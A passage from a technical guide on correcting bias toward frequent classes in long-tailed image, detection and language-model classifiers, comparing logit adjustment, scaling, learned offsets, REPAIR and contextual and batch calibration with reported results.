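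| Helena | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 29.0% |

Tuned scaling beat tuned shifting by about two points on CIFAR-100-LT, well beyond the variation between runs. On the other datasets, the two performed about the same. Without tuning, scaling at the theoretical exponent lowered accuracy on ImageNet-LT by six points compared with the uncorrected network. Many-shot recall fell from 68.1% to 38.9%, while few-shot recall rose from 17.0% to 52.3%. The untuned, full-strength shift improved on the uncorrected network in every row.

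To test the theory more directly, Hasegawa and Sato built a classifier that uses the calculated boundary for each pair of classes and takes a vote. Scaling matched its accuracy on every dataset tested, even CIFAR-10-LT, where the two methods' boundaries differ considerably. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that scaling works for the reason they give.

The best exponents offer some guidance for tuning:

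| Dataset and network | Accuracy on training data | Best γ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet34 | 100% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNeXt50 | 100% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet34 | 100% | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt50 | 86.6% | 0.20 |
| Helena | 42.1% | 0.48 |

Hasegawa and Sato suggest trying exponents a little above 0.5 if the network fits its training data perfectly, and allowing for smaller values if it doesn't. This rule is rough, since the network trained on Helena had the poorest fit but needed almost exactly 0.5. The choice matters because the exponent is applied to the ratio of class sizes. At an imbalance factor of 100, an exponent of 0.2 multiplies the rarest class's logit by 2.5 relative to the most common one, and 0.71 multiplies it by 26.

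The search for the exponent covered 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and used 20 held-out images of every class. The rarest CIFAR-100-LT classes have only about five training images each, so most practitioners with similar data could not set aside 20 per class for tuning. Even with that many, the exponent chosen on CIFAR-10-LT varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.52.

### Object detection and the background class

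An object detector proposes many boxes in an image and classifies the contents of each. Besides the object classes, it usually has a background class for boxes that contain no object. In *On Model Calibration for Long-Tailed Object Detection and Instance Segmentation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted output correction to this setting with a method called NorCal. It divides the exponential of each object logit by N_k^γ, where N_k is the number of training images that contain the class, and then rescales all the scores to add up to 1.

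NorCal multiplies scores, which shifts the logits in the same way as logit adjustment at strength γ with image counts as the class sizes. The problem with negative values arises only when a correction multiplies the logits themselves.

NorCal leaves the background logit alone. Nearly every image contains background, so counting images gives no sensible class size for it, and changing its logit would not alter the order of the object classes anyway. It still takes part in the rescaling, which affects how boxes rank against each other. Suppose wolves are rare, foxes and dogs are common, and the method divides fox and dog scores by 4:

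| Box | Scores before (wolf, fox, dog, background) | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| A, a dog | 0.00, 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 |
| B, a wolf | 0.30, 0.00, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.00, 0.27, 0.18 |

The correction moves box A's dog score above that of box B, which shows a wolf. Division alone would have left B ahead, at 0.15 against 0.125. The order matters because the usual measure, average precision (AP), is higher when a detector ranks a class's correct boxes above the wrong ones. A correction can therefore improve AP for common classes too.

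Pan and colleagues tested NorCal on LVIS, a detection dataset with 1,203 classes. On a standard detector that already used resampling, NorCal raised AP from 12.3 to 19.3 for rare classes, from 21.3 to 24.2 for common ones and from 28.6 to 29.0 for frequent ones. When they used weight norms in place of image counts, AP for rare classes reached only 13.2. On COCO, a detection dataset whose classes are much closer in size, overall AP rose only from 37.93 to 37.96.

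Some detectors have a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and no background score. Rescaling fails on these detectors because it greatly raises the scores of background boxes, which are low for every class. On one such detector, shifting without rescaling raised AP from 27.0 to 27.5, but adding rescaling cut it to 18.6. Multiplying the logits, also without rescaling, gave 27.4, so whether the scores were shifted or scaled mattered far less than how background was handled.

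*Logit Normalization for Long-tail Object Detection* (2022) both shifts and scales each class's logits, using their mean and standard deviation on the training images. Treating background like any other class harmed detection here too, so the method separately sets a margin between background and the object classes.

*Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* (Alexandridis, Elezi and colleagues, 2024) adds information about where objects appear. The method subtracts the logarithm of each object class's frequency from its score, leaving the background score unchanged. It then divides each object class's probability by a power of the class's fractal dimension, a number from 0 to 2 that describes how evenly the class spreads across the image. Finally, it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

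The method estimates the dimension by laying finer and finer grids over the image area and counting the cells that contain at least one object of the class. The dimension is the slope of the log count against the log grid size. It is about 1 for objects along a line and 2 for an even spread. A class with n objects gets grids of at most √n by √n cells, since four objects, for example, can fill no more than a two-by-two grid. Classes with fewer than four objects get a value of 1. The birdbath class, with 12 objects, has a dimension of 1.67, and the cow class has 1.80. At the chosen power of 2, the method lowers the cow score by about 14% relative to the birdbath score.

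On LVIS, the full method raised overall AP from 25.7 to 28.6 and rare-class AP from 15.8 to 23.0. Alexandridis and colleagues report that it beats NorCal by 3.4 points, but their NorCal figures match those that Pan and colleagues obtained with a weaker detector, whose AP was 22.6 before correction. The full method improved its detector's AP by 2.9 points, and NorCal improved the weaker detector's by 2.6.

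Most of the newer method's gain also comes from class frequency, which on its own reaches 28.0. The base of the logarithm matters more than location: base 10 gave 28.0, natural logarithms 25.8 and base 2 only 19.9. Changing the base is the same as changing τ. Natural logarithms apply the full theoretical correction (τ = 1), which was almost useless on this detector, while base 10 corresponds to τ = 0.43 and worked well.

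### What to check before choosing

Scaling requires the raw logits, so if a model outputs only probabilities, engineers can use logit adjustment instead. If the logits are available, engineers can count how many tail-class examples in the calibration set have a negative logit for the true class and a positive one for another class. Scaling can't correct these examples with any exponent, so it will help little if they make up a large share of the tail-class errors.

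It makes sense to list the weight norms in order of class size before trying τ-norm. The method has nothing to correct if the norms don't fall from head to tail, as may happen after training with Adam, or if the final layer fixes them all at 1. Scaling by class size avoids this problem, but it still needs a calibration set for choosing the exponent, since 0.5 can do serious damage. Without such a set, logit adjustment at τ = 1 is safer than scaling by class size for an image classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

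After logit adjustment, softmax still gives probabilities for a specified class mix, and engineers can weigh these by how serious each kind of error is. Scaled logits don't give such probabilities and are useful only for picking a class. If the application only needs a class, engineers can run both corrections on the same saved logits, compare the recall for each class, and choose scaling only if its advantage is larger than the uncertainty in those recalls.

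## Learn the correction from held-out labelled examples

Logit adjustment and class-size scaling calculate the correction for each class from its number of training examples. Engineers with enough held-out labelled examples can instead fit an offset for each class to the errors the model makes on them. This also corrects biases unrelated to class size, but a rare class may have too few held-out examples for a reliable fit. No fixed offset can correct errors that depend on the picture as well as the class.

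### Fit one offset per class

The corrected score for class k is z_k + a_k, where a_k is the class offset. Using the saved logits of the calibration set, engineers find the offsets that minimise

average of −log p(correct class) + λ(a_1² + … + a_K²),

where p is the softmax of the corrected scores. The average is the usual cross-entropy, and the second part is a penalty on large offsets, with a strength λ that engineers choose. The function is convex, so a standard optimiser finds the minimum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, fit offsets with a similar objective in under 30 seconds on one processor, even for a dataset with 8,142 classes.

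Suppose a calibration set has equal numbers of dogs and wolves. For half the pictures, the model's wolf logit is 1 below its dog logit, and 80% of those pictures show wolves. For the other half, the wolf logit is 4 below, and 20% show wolves. Without a penalty, the best offset for wolf relative to dog is 2.5. It gives wolf probabilities of 82% and 18%, close to the true shares. The model then has 80% recall for both classes. If the training set had 100 dogs for every wolf, full logit adjustment would add 4.6 to the wolf logit, and the model would classify every picture as a wolf.

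The offsets correct the scores for the class mix of the calibration set. A balanced set gives the offsets that balanced accuracy requires, but a set with the same mix as the training data leaves the common classes' advantage in place. Engineers then have to either subtract the log class priors afterwards or weight each class in the loss. Wang and colleagues note that giving class k a weight of w_k adds log w_k to its ideal score, so a weight of 1/π_k has the same effect as subtracting log π_k. Subtracting is usually steadier, because weighting can make a handful of wolf pictures count as much as thousands of dog pictures.

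Engineers who can retrain the model can also use the fitted correction in the training loss. *Class-attribute Priors* (2024) searches for the best logit adjustment on a 20% validation set, then trains a new network on all the data with that adjustment in its loss. The new network did better than the original did with its scores adjusted.

### Stabilise the offsets of rare classes

If a class has no calibration examples, lowering its score always reduces the loss, so without a penalty its offset falls without limit and the model never predicts the class. With only two or three examples, the offset is finite but depends heavily on which pictures happened to be in the set.

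The penalty limits this by pulling every offset toward zero, and so toward the uncorrected model and its bias. If engineers apply logit adjustment before fitting the offsets, the penalty pulls toward the logit-adjusted model instead. The right penalty strength also depends on the size of the logits. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) therefore apply temperature scaling first. They also weaken the penalty as the calibration set grows.

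Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves each noisy offset toward the mean offset of classes of similar size. Wang and colleagues calculate the new offset as

(1 − w_k) × a_k + w_k × m, with w_k = s_k² / (s_k² + v²).

Here m is the group's mean offset, s_k² is the sampling variance of the fitted offset, and v² is the variance of the true offsets across classes in the group. Engineers can estimate s_k² by refitting the offsets on random resamples of the calibration set.

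Suppose the fitted wolf offset is 3.0, with a sampling variance of 0.8. Similar-sized classes have a mean offset of 1.5, and v² is 0.2. Then w is 0.8, and the wolf offset shrinks to 1.8. If the sampling variance were 0.05 instead, the offset would shrink only to 2.7.

In tests on artificial data, shrinkage helped most when classes had very few calibration examples. Wang and colleagues list settings with only one group for each of their real image and medical datasets, so every class in a dataset shrank toward the same mean. Separate groups are safer when head and tail classes need very different offsets, because a shared mean pulls those offsets together and restores part of the bias.

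### Add a scale for each class

Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues defined as a method of confidence calibration, fits a factor v_k and an offset b_k for each class k, changing the class's score from z_k to v_k z_k + b_k. If every v_k is 1, the correction only adds the learned offsets. If all the factors are equal, vector scaling becomes the calibration with one temperature and an offset per class that Alexandari and colleagues used to make EM reliable.

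Vector scaling fits a factor and an offset for each class, so K classes require 2K numbers, and a small calibration set may have too few examples to estimate them well. Berta and colleagues compared methods on a 161-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy on test images by 0.035, while vector scaling without penalties raised it by 0.007. With separate penalties on the factors and the offsets, vector scaling lowered it by 0.037. The methods ranked in the same order across 1,365 experiments with tabular data, with average reductions of 0.015 for temperature scaling, 0.005 for plain vector scaling and 0.017 for the penalised version. Cross-entropy measures the quality of the probabilities, so these results don't show how much each method reduces a bias toward head classes.

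Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Alignment*, tested factors and offsets on long-tailed data. Their method, DisAlign, changes each logit to

z_k + g(x) × (α_k z_k + β_k),

where g(x) is a number computed from the image's features that controls how strongly the correction applies to that image. They fitted all of this on the training images, with larger weights for rarer classes. These are the results on ImageNet-LT:

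| Correction | Average recall | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 64.0% | 33.8% | 5.8% |
| Offsets only | 49.9% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 21.2% |
| Factors only | 50.1% | 60.4% | 48.0% | 28.8% |
| Both | 51.3% | 59.9% | 49.9% | 31.8% |

Either the offsets or the factors alone achieve most of the gain, so their effects overlap considerably. The paper also lists 50.4% for logit adjustment, which matches the result of Menon and colleagues. Their network already scored 46.9% before correction, so the comparison makes DisAlign's advantage look too small.

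### Aim at a chosen measure or at the worst class

Minimising cross-entropy doesn't necessarily give the best balanced accuracy, macro F1 or worst-class recall, so some methods optimise the chosen measure directly. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino, 2025) subtracts a threshold from each class's probability and picks the class with the largest result. It tries many sets of thresholds on labelled data and keeps the set that scores best on the chosen measure. With two classes, this is equivalent to adding an offset to the logits, but with more classes the predictions can differ. The search is practical only for a few classes because thresholds that add up to 1, in steps of 0.1, have 66 combinations for three classes, about 92,000 for ten and about 43 trillion for a hundred.

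*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) introduces DROPS, a method that gives up some average recall to improve recall on the worst classes. It aims to maximise weighted recall under the least favourable set of class weights g_1 to g_K within a distance δ of equal weights. This target is balanced accuracy when δ is 0, and worst-class recall when δ is large enough for all the weight to fall on one class.

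They prove that the best scores for this kind of goal come from the target-mix formula, with the weights g_k in place of the expected class shares. The offset is therefore log g_k − log π_k, which is logit adjustment plus an extra amount for classes that are doing badly. The fitting repeats three steps on the calibration set:

1. Adjust a number λ, raising it if the weights have moved further than δ from equality and lowering it otherwise.
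2. Set each g_k in proportion to exp(L_k / λ), where L_k is the average loss on class k with the current correction.
3. Recalculate the corrected probabilities with the new weights.

The final classifier averages the corrected probabilities from all rounds. In each round, the extra offset for wolf relative to dog is wolf's loss minus dog's loss, divided by λ. If the losses are 1.2 for wolf and 0.2 for dog, the extra offset is 1.0 when λ is 1 and 2.0 when λ is 0.5.

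Wei and colleagues compared DROPS with logit adjustment on the CIFAR datasets at an imbalance factor of 100, averaging over five runs:

| Dataset and measure | Uncorrected | Logit adjustment | DROPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, balanced accuracy | 69.3% | 77.9% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, worst-class recall | 36.0% | 63.2% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, balanced accuracy | 38.0% | 43.7% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, worst-class recall | 0.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% |

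On CIFAR-10-LT, DROPS improved both worst-class and average accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT, worst-class accuracy rose by about five points and average accuracy fell by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs, but the corrected model still misclassified more than 90% of the worst class's images. The held-out set was also unusually large. It was a tenth of the original, balanced training data, or roughly 50 images per CIFAR-100 class, while the rarest class had about five images for training.

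DROPS can also target groups within classes. Wei and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with two classes, and divided each class by a further attribute. Scaling the probability of one class by a single number raised accuracy for the worst group from 44.9% to 79.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90.7%. If the attribute is known for every input at deployment, engineers can fit a separate set of offsets for each of its values.

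### When every fixed offset must fail

The fixed offsets described so far assume that a class needs the same correction on every input. Wang and colleagues study when this is true. They define the residual correction as the gap between a class's ideal score, which is the logarithm of its true probability, and the score the model gave it. They split this gap into a class part, which is the same for every input, and a pairwise part, which depends on the input and on the classes competing with the true one. If there is no pairwise part, a set of fixed offsets gives the best possible ranking on every input.

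Their example is a classifier trained on many more cats than leopards. It gives these probabilities for three pictures:

| Picture | Cat | Leopard | Cat logit minus leopard logit | Extra offset for leopard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leopard | 56% | 44% | 0.24 | Must exceed 0.24 |
| Distant, half-hidden leopard | 70% | 30% | 0.85 | Must exceed 0.85 |
| Cat | 67% | 33% | 0.71 | Must be below 0.71 |

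No number is above 0.85 and below 0.71, so any fixed offset gets at least one picture wrong.

The same proof works for any two classes u and v. Let t(x) be the amount by which the model scores v above u on input x, and let d be the offset of u minus the offset of v. If u should win on x, d must be greater than t(x). If v should win on another input x′, d must be less than t(x′). Both conditions can hold only if t(x) is less than t(x′). Otherwise, no fixed offsets work for both inputs, whatever method produced them.

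In the theorem, "should win" means that the class is more probable given everything in the picture, and a label alone doesn't establish that. If most pictures that look like the distant leopard show cats, "cat" is the best answer for all of them, and a fixed offset that misclassifies this leopard may still be the best correction. Any rule will make some errors because some pictures are ambiguous, so a few leopards and cats in the wrong order don't prove that a fixed offset has failed.

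### How REPAIR adapts the correction

Wang and colleagues built a method called REPAIR to estimate both parts of the correction. It works in five steps:

1. Take the ten classes with the highest logits as a shortlist.
2. Compare each class on the shortlist with each of its nine rivals. The features are the differences in their logits and ranks, the log ratios of their probabilities and training-set sizes, and, where available, a measure of how similar the classes are. For species, the measure is distance in the biological classification. For diseases, it is the overlap in their recorded symptoms.
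3. Multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results for each rival, and average over the nine rivals. This is the pairwise correction.
4. Add the logit, the learned class offset and the pairwise correction.
5. Choose the class with the highest total.

Every class uses the same feature weights, so the pairwise correction adds only four or five fitted numbers. Engineers fit these weights and the class offsets together by minimising cross-entropy over the shortlist, with penalties on both. They then shrink the offsets. They use only calibration examples whose true class is on the shortlist and leave the original network unchanged.

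Averaging over rivals simplifies the pairwise correction. Every feature except similarity is the class's value minus its rival's value. Averaging this difference over the shortlist gives a multiple of the class's own value, minus a constant that all ten classes share. The logit and probability features therefore act as a temperature, and the size feature acts as logit adjustment with a fitted strength. The other classes on the shortlist affect how two classes compare only through rank and similarity.

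This limits what REPAIR can do with the cat and leopard pictures. If the shortlist held only those two classes, cat would rank first in all three pictures and their similarity would cancel out. The corrected gap would then be a straight-line function of the original gap. Any such function that ranks leopard first at gaps of 0.24 and 0.85 also ranks it first at 0.71, where the answer should be "cat". REPAIR can classify all three correctly only if a longer shortlist supplies more information. For instance, jaguar and cheetah might appear on the shortlists for the leopard pictures but not on the one for the cat.

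### What REPAIR adds to learned offsets

Wang and colleagues ran tests on nine datasets. GMDB contains facial photographs of people with rare genetic disorders, and RareBench contains written descriptions of rare-disease cases. Four others are text datasets for classifying emotions (GoEmotions), requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE), news topics (HuffPost-LT) and named entities (Few-NERD).

Their accuracy figures count only inputs whose true class is on the ten-class shortlist, because no reordering of the shortlist can correct the others:

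| Dataset | Uncorrected | Logit adjustment | Learned offsets | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 54.4% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| GMDB | 64.0% | 70.6% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| RareBench | 59.4% | 62.5% | 66.2% | 85.6% |
| GoEmotions | 58.1% | 58.5% | 58.8% | 58.9% |
| MASSIVE | 55.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| HuffPost-LT | 66.5% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 67.0% |
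| Few-NERD | 37.1% | 38.1% | 38.6% | 39.7% |

On the ninth dataset, Places-LT, REPAIR beat learned offsets by 0.4 points. The table shows overall accuracy, which can hide gains for rare classes and losses for frequent ones.

For ImageNet-LT, the true class was on the shortlist for 76.7% of test images, so accuracy over all test images was 41.7% without correction, 47.2% with logit adjustment, 47.4% with learned offsets and 47.6% with REPAIR. Logit adjustment gave nearly all the improvement, and at full strength it needs no calibration set. Learning the offsets took 20 labelled images per class, four times as many as the rarest classes had for training. DisAlign reached 51.3% from an almost identical starting accuracy, though on a slightly different set of test images.

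iNaturalist is a weak test of REPAIR. The true species was on the shortlist for only 37.8% of images, so the uncorrected network's accuracy over all images was just 17.8%. Other researchers' uncorrected networks scored above 60% on this dataset, and the corrections might rank differently on one of those.

REPAIR's lead on GMDB depends on how well the offsets were fitted. The research group's code repository, WGLab's *REPAIR*, gives the same 72.3% for REPAIR but only 67.4% for learned offsets, so the lead is 4.9 points instead of 0.9. In a separate experiment with a different calibration split, it was 3.3 points. The offsets are hard to fit because the calibration set has only 849 photographs for 508 diseases. If about half of them have the true disease on the shortlist, as in the test set, there is less than one usable example per disease on average.

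In that separate experiment, removing the symptom-similarity feature changed REPAIR's accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The remaining components were a temperature, an adjustment for class size and the rank feature. The learned-offset baseline has no temperature, and Wang and colleagues didn't test a version with one. Part of REPAIR's advantage might therefore come from the temperature, which engineers can fit along with the offsets without using REPAIR.

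Symptom similarity can still improve the order of the list. In one case from GMDB, the uncorrected shortlist ranked the correct diagnosis, Kabuki syndrome, eighth and the related CHARGE syndrome fifth. Logit adjustment moved Kabuki to first place but dropped CHARGE to seventh. REPAIR put Kabuki first and CHARGE second, which is more useful to a doctor who wants to consider both.

The gain is by far the largest on RareBench, but only 32 of its 78 test cases had the true disease on the shortlist. On average, REPAIR got about 27 of these right and learned offsets about 21, so the 19-point lead comes from about six cases. Wang and colleagues resampled the 32 cases 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 6 to 31 points for the lead. They had also trained the model on faces, but tested it here on written symptoms with a blank image. The result suggests that REPAIR can help a model outside its usual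 conditions, but the sample is too small to predict the size of the gain elsewhere.

The text tasks give stronger evidence that input-dependent correction can be worthwhile. REPAIR beat learned offsets by 1.8 points on MASSIVE, 1.1 on Few-NERD and 0.8 on HuffPost-LT, but by less than 0.1 on GoEmotions. On HuffPost-LT, the learned offsets did worse than no correction, and REPAIR beat logit adjustment by only 0.4 points.

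### Choose between a fixed and an input-dependent correction

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called threshold dispersion to find classes that a fixed offset may not suit. For each rival of a class such as leopard, engineers collect the inputs that have both classes on the shortlist. They subtract the leopard logit from the rival's logit for each input, then calculate the standard deviation of these gaps. The class's threshold dispersion is the largest standard deviation for any rival.

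On artificial data with conflicting pairs of classes, REPAIR beat learned offsets by 6 points in the fifth of rare classes with the lowest dispersion and by 30 points in the fifth with the highest. Its lead on GMDB was also smallest in the lowest fifth and largest in the highest, but on iNaturalist it was small in every fifth.

A fixed offset can still work when dispersion is high. If the model scores leopard far above cat on leopard pictures and far below cat on cat pictures, the gaps vary widely, but one offset can suit them all. Calculating the dispersion separately for pictures of each true class removes this effect, though clear and blurred leopards will still have different gaps. Dispersion is best used to decide which classes to examine.

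Engineers should choose a correction based on results from held-out data. They can divide the calibration set into five parts, fit each correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They should compare at least logit adjustment, learned offsets with a temperature, and REPAIR, using the measure that matters in use, over all inputs, including those whose true class missed the shortlist. If REPAIR's lead comes from only a handful of examples, the fixed correction is the better choice, because it is easier to check and doesn't depend on which other classes are on the shortlist.

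## Correct pretrained models whose training frequencies are unknown

Many people now classify with models that were not trained on their classes. A language model can sort film reviews from a prompt, and an image-text model can sort photographs given only the class names. These models also favour some labels, but there are no class counts to correct with, so engineers have to estimate the bias from the models' own outputs.

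### Where the bias comes from

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. To classify a review, engineers put it in a prompt, perhaps with a few labelled examples, and look up the probabilities of the label names, such as "Positive" and "Negative". They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, compare them, and use their logarithms as logits.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three causes of bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and label names common in its training text. On a test set with 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Reordering the same four examples in the prompt could change its accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. Because the bias depends partly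 on the prompt, counting how often each label name appears in the training text would not be enough to measure it.

The three causes usually shift the probabilities in a simple way that an offset can correct. Zhao and colleagues found that, with one prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive when the threshold for a positive label was the usual 50%, but reached 94% accuracy when it was 68%.

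CLIP, the image-text model used in most of this research, turns an image and a caption such as "a photo of a wolf" into two lists of numbers and uses their similarity as the logit for "wolf". OpenAI trained it on images and captions from the web, where some subjects are far more common than others. A class name can also describe its class badly. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft model named without its manufacturer.

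### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content:

1. Put "N/A" in the prompt where the review would go.
2. Record the probability of each label.
3. For each real review, divide the label probabilities by the recorded ones and pick the label with the largest result.

With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Suppose the same prompt gives a review 58% for positive and 42% for negative. Dividing these by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The threshold for answering "Positive" rises from 50% to 61.8%, which is the same as lowering the "Positive" logit by 0.48 relative to the "Negative" logit. This is logit adjustment with the model's probabilities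 for "N/A" in place of the class prior.

Zhao and colleagues average the model's label probabilities for three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word. The method needs no data, but it requires access to the label probabilities and three extra runs of the model whenever engineers write or change a prompt. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

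Contextual calibration assumes that an input without content should get equal probabilities for every class. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails when the task is to compare two texts. For example, when a model judges whether a sentence answers a question and both are replaced with "N/A", the texts match, so the model leans towards "yes". Contextual calibration treats this preference as bias and corrects for it. On a task of this kind, it cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

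### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues estimate the bias from real inputs instead. Their method, batch calibration, runs the model on a batch of unlabelled inputs, averages each label's log-probability over the batch, and subtracts that average from the label's score on every input. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting the average log-odds:

| Review | Probability of "Positive" | Log-odds | Log-odds minus average (1.21) | Answer |
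|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.20 | 0.99 | Positive |
| B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.18 | Positive |
| C | 70% | 0.85 | −0.36 | Negative |
| D | 60% | 0.41 | −0.80 | Negative |

The uncorrected model labels all four reviews positive. Some versions of the correction average the model's probabilities for each class and divide by those averages, as in correcting with the effective prior. Here that puts the threshold at 75% instead of 77%, which doesn't change any of the corrected labels.

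These are the average accuracies on 13 language tasks, with one labelled example of each class in the prompt:

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results, and a running average can refine the estimate as more arrive. Engineers with some labelled examples can multiply the subtracted average by a strength factor and tune that factor, much as they would tune τ. In a separate comparison, tuning raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%, although accuracy fell slightly on five of the 13 tasks.

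Batch calibration works best when the labels are about equally common in the batch. Suppose a batch has 95 harmless messages and 5 harmful ones. A model gives the harmless messages log-odds of being harmful spread evenly from −5 to −1, and gives each harmful message log-odds of 3. With a threshold of 0, the model makes no mistakes. Batch calibration moves the threshold to the batch's average, −2.7, so the model wrongly flags about 40 harmless messages.

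More recent models still show label bias. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examines cases where a model gives one label far too often. Contextual calibration repaired 6 of 12 such cases for Llama-3 and 4 of 7 for Qwen3.5. It repaired only 6 of 26 for three diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The paper treats batch calibration as a way to locate the bias and does not recommend deploying it.

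*RBCorr* (2026) compares both methods with its own correction. RBCorr generally gave the largest gains on questions with two or three possible answers, while batch calibration did so on questions with four. A correction estimated for one model seldom worked well for another. It kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias in only 105 of 1,008 pairs of models, so engineers should estimate the correction again when they change models.

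### Search for even recall with labelled examples

Contextual and batch calibration remove a model's average preference for some labels, but recall can still differ between classes. With labelled examples, engineers can search directly for a correction that reduces these differences. Lin and You built the first of three such methods, DNIP (Debiasing as Nonlinear Integer Programming), to reduce COBias, the average gap in recall between pairs of classes. DNIP multiplies each class's probability by a weight, which has the same effect as a class offset.

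The weights come from a fixed list, such as 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 1. The search looks for the combination that minimises

error rate + a × COBias + b × M,

where M is a term that falls as the predicted and true labels agree more closely, measured by pointwise mutual information. Engineers choose the numbers a and b.

Like balanced accuracy, this objective moves in steps, so gradient methods don't work. Lin and colleagues describe the search they use instead, called simulated annealing:

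1. Start with every class uncorrected.
2. Pick a class at random and give it a different correction.
3. Recalculate the objective on the labelled examples. If it fell, keep the change. If it rose by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d / T).
4. Reduce T, the "temperature", by 5% after each round of changes, and finally return the best combination found.

Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from combinations that no single change can improve. At a temperature of T = 0.1, it accepts a rise of 0.05 about 61% of the time, but at T = 0.01 it does so less than 1% of the time. With the published settings, T starts at 200,000 and is still about 90 when the search ends, within 150 rounds. Unless a or b is very large, the search therefore accepts almost every change and is close to a random walk that keeps its best result. The search took between 5 and 97 seconds per task, so a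 lower starting temperature is quick to try.

*Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak* (Lin and You, 2024) introduced the second method, FuRud, which can raise some probabilities of a class and lower others. It adjusts each class's probabilities with one of 19 functions. Most are triangular, meaning they are 0 up to a probability a, rise in a straight line to 1 at b, and fall back to 0 at c. One of the 19 leaves the probability unchanged. FuRud chooses the functions by minimising the error rate, COBias and a penalty for any class whose recall is below a chosen minimum.

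For one news story about unemployment, the language model gave "World" a probability of 0.42 and "Business" 0.32. The function the search had chosen for "Business", with a = 0.125, b = 0.25 and c = 0.375, turned 0.32 into about 0.45. The functions for the other topics turned their probabilities into 0, so the answer changed correctly to "Business". But the same "Business" function would turn a probability of 0.60 into 0. (If every class scores 0, FuRud goes back to the original probabilities.) A class offset never lowers a class's score because its probability is higher, so FuRud's functions need more careful checking on new data than offsets do.

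In the third method, DCS (Debiasing at Class and Sample levels), the search picks either one of 30 weights or one of the 19 functions to correct each class. With 14 classes, that allows about 5 × 10²³ combinations. DCS uses the same objective as DNIP.

These are the average results on seven text tasks for Llama-2-13B, with one example in the prompt:

| Correction | Accuracy | COBias |
|---|---|---|
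| None | 59.4% | 40.5 points |
| Batch calibration | 62.6% | 27.9 points |
| DNIP | 69.2% | 14.3 points |
| FuRud, as first reported | 72.0% | 17.8 points |
| FuRud, as reported with DCS | 67.2% | 15.1 points |
| DCS | 72.2% | 15.0 points |

Batch calibration used no labels, while the last three methods used all or part of each task's training data. DCS was the most accurate, but DNIP had slightly more even recall. DNIP's advantage in COBias grew with more examples in the prompt. With five examples, DNIP's COBias was 10.3 points, compared with 14.7 for DCS.

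One dataset, of drug pairs labeled by how they interact, strongly affects the averages. It accounts for about 60% of DCS's lead over DNIP. It also explains why FuRud's average is lower in the second report. FuRud's accuracy on this dataset was 69.3% in the first report and 29.4% in the second, while its average on the other six tasks rose by about a point. Most of the dataset's examples are labeled "Negative", meaning no interaction, and the uncorrected model almost never gave that answer. With one prompt, DCS raised recall for "Negative" from 0% to 81%, but recall for three of the other four classes fell from 84% to 9%, from 55% to 6% and from 89% to 12%. Overall accuracy rose sharply, while balanced accuracy fell from 46% to 24%. With the other two prompts, balanced accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points.

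When Lin and colleagues dropped COBias from the objective and minimised only the error rate, accuracy on this dataset reached 82.2%, with a COBias of 39.8 points. Always answering "Negative" would give a COBias of exactly 40 points, so the search had come close to that solution. Average accuracy on the other six tasks is a better guide to what the methods add. It was 68.0% without correction, 74.0% with DNIP and 75.4% with DCS.

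Lin and colleagues tested no model family newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Going from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised uncorrected accuracy on the drug task only from 7.2% to 8.8%, so size alone did not remove the bias. A current model may be much more accurate before correction and so gain less from it. The method needs only label probabilities and labelled examples, so engineers can measure the gain on their own model in minutes.

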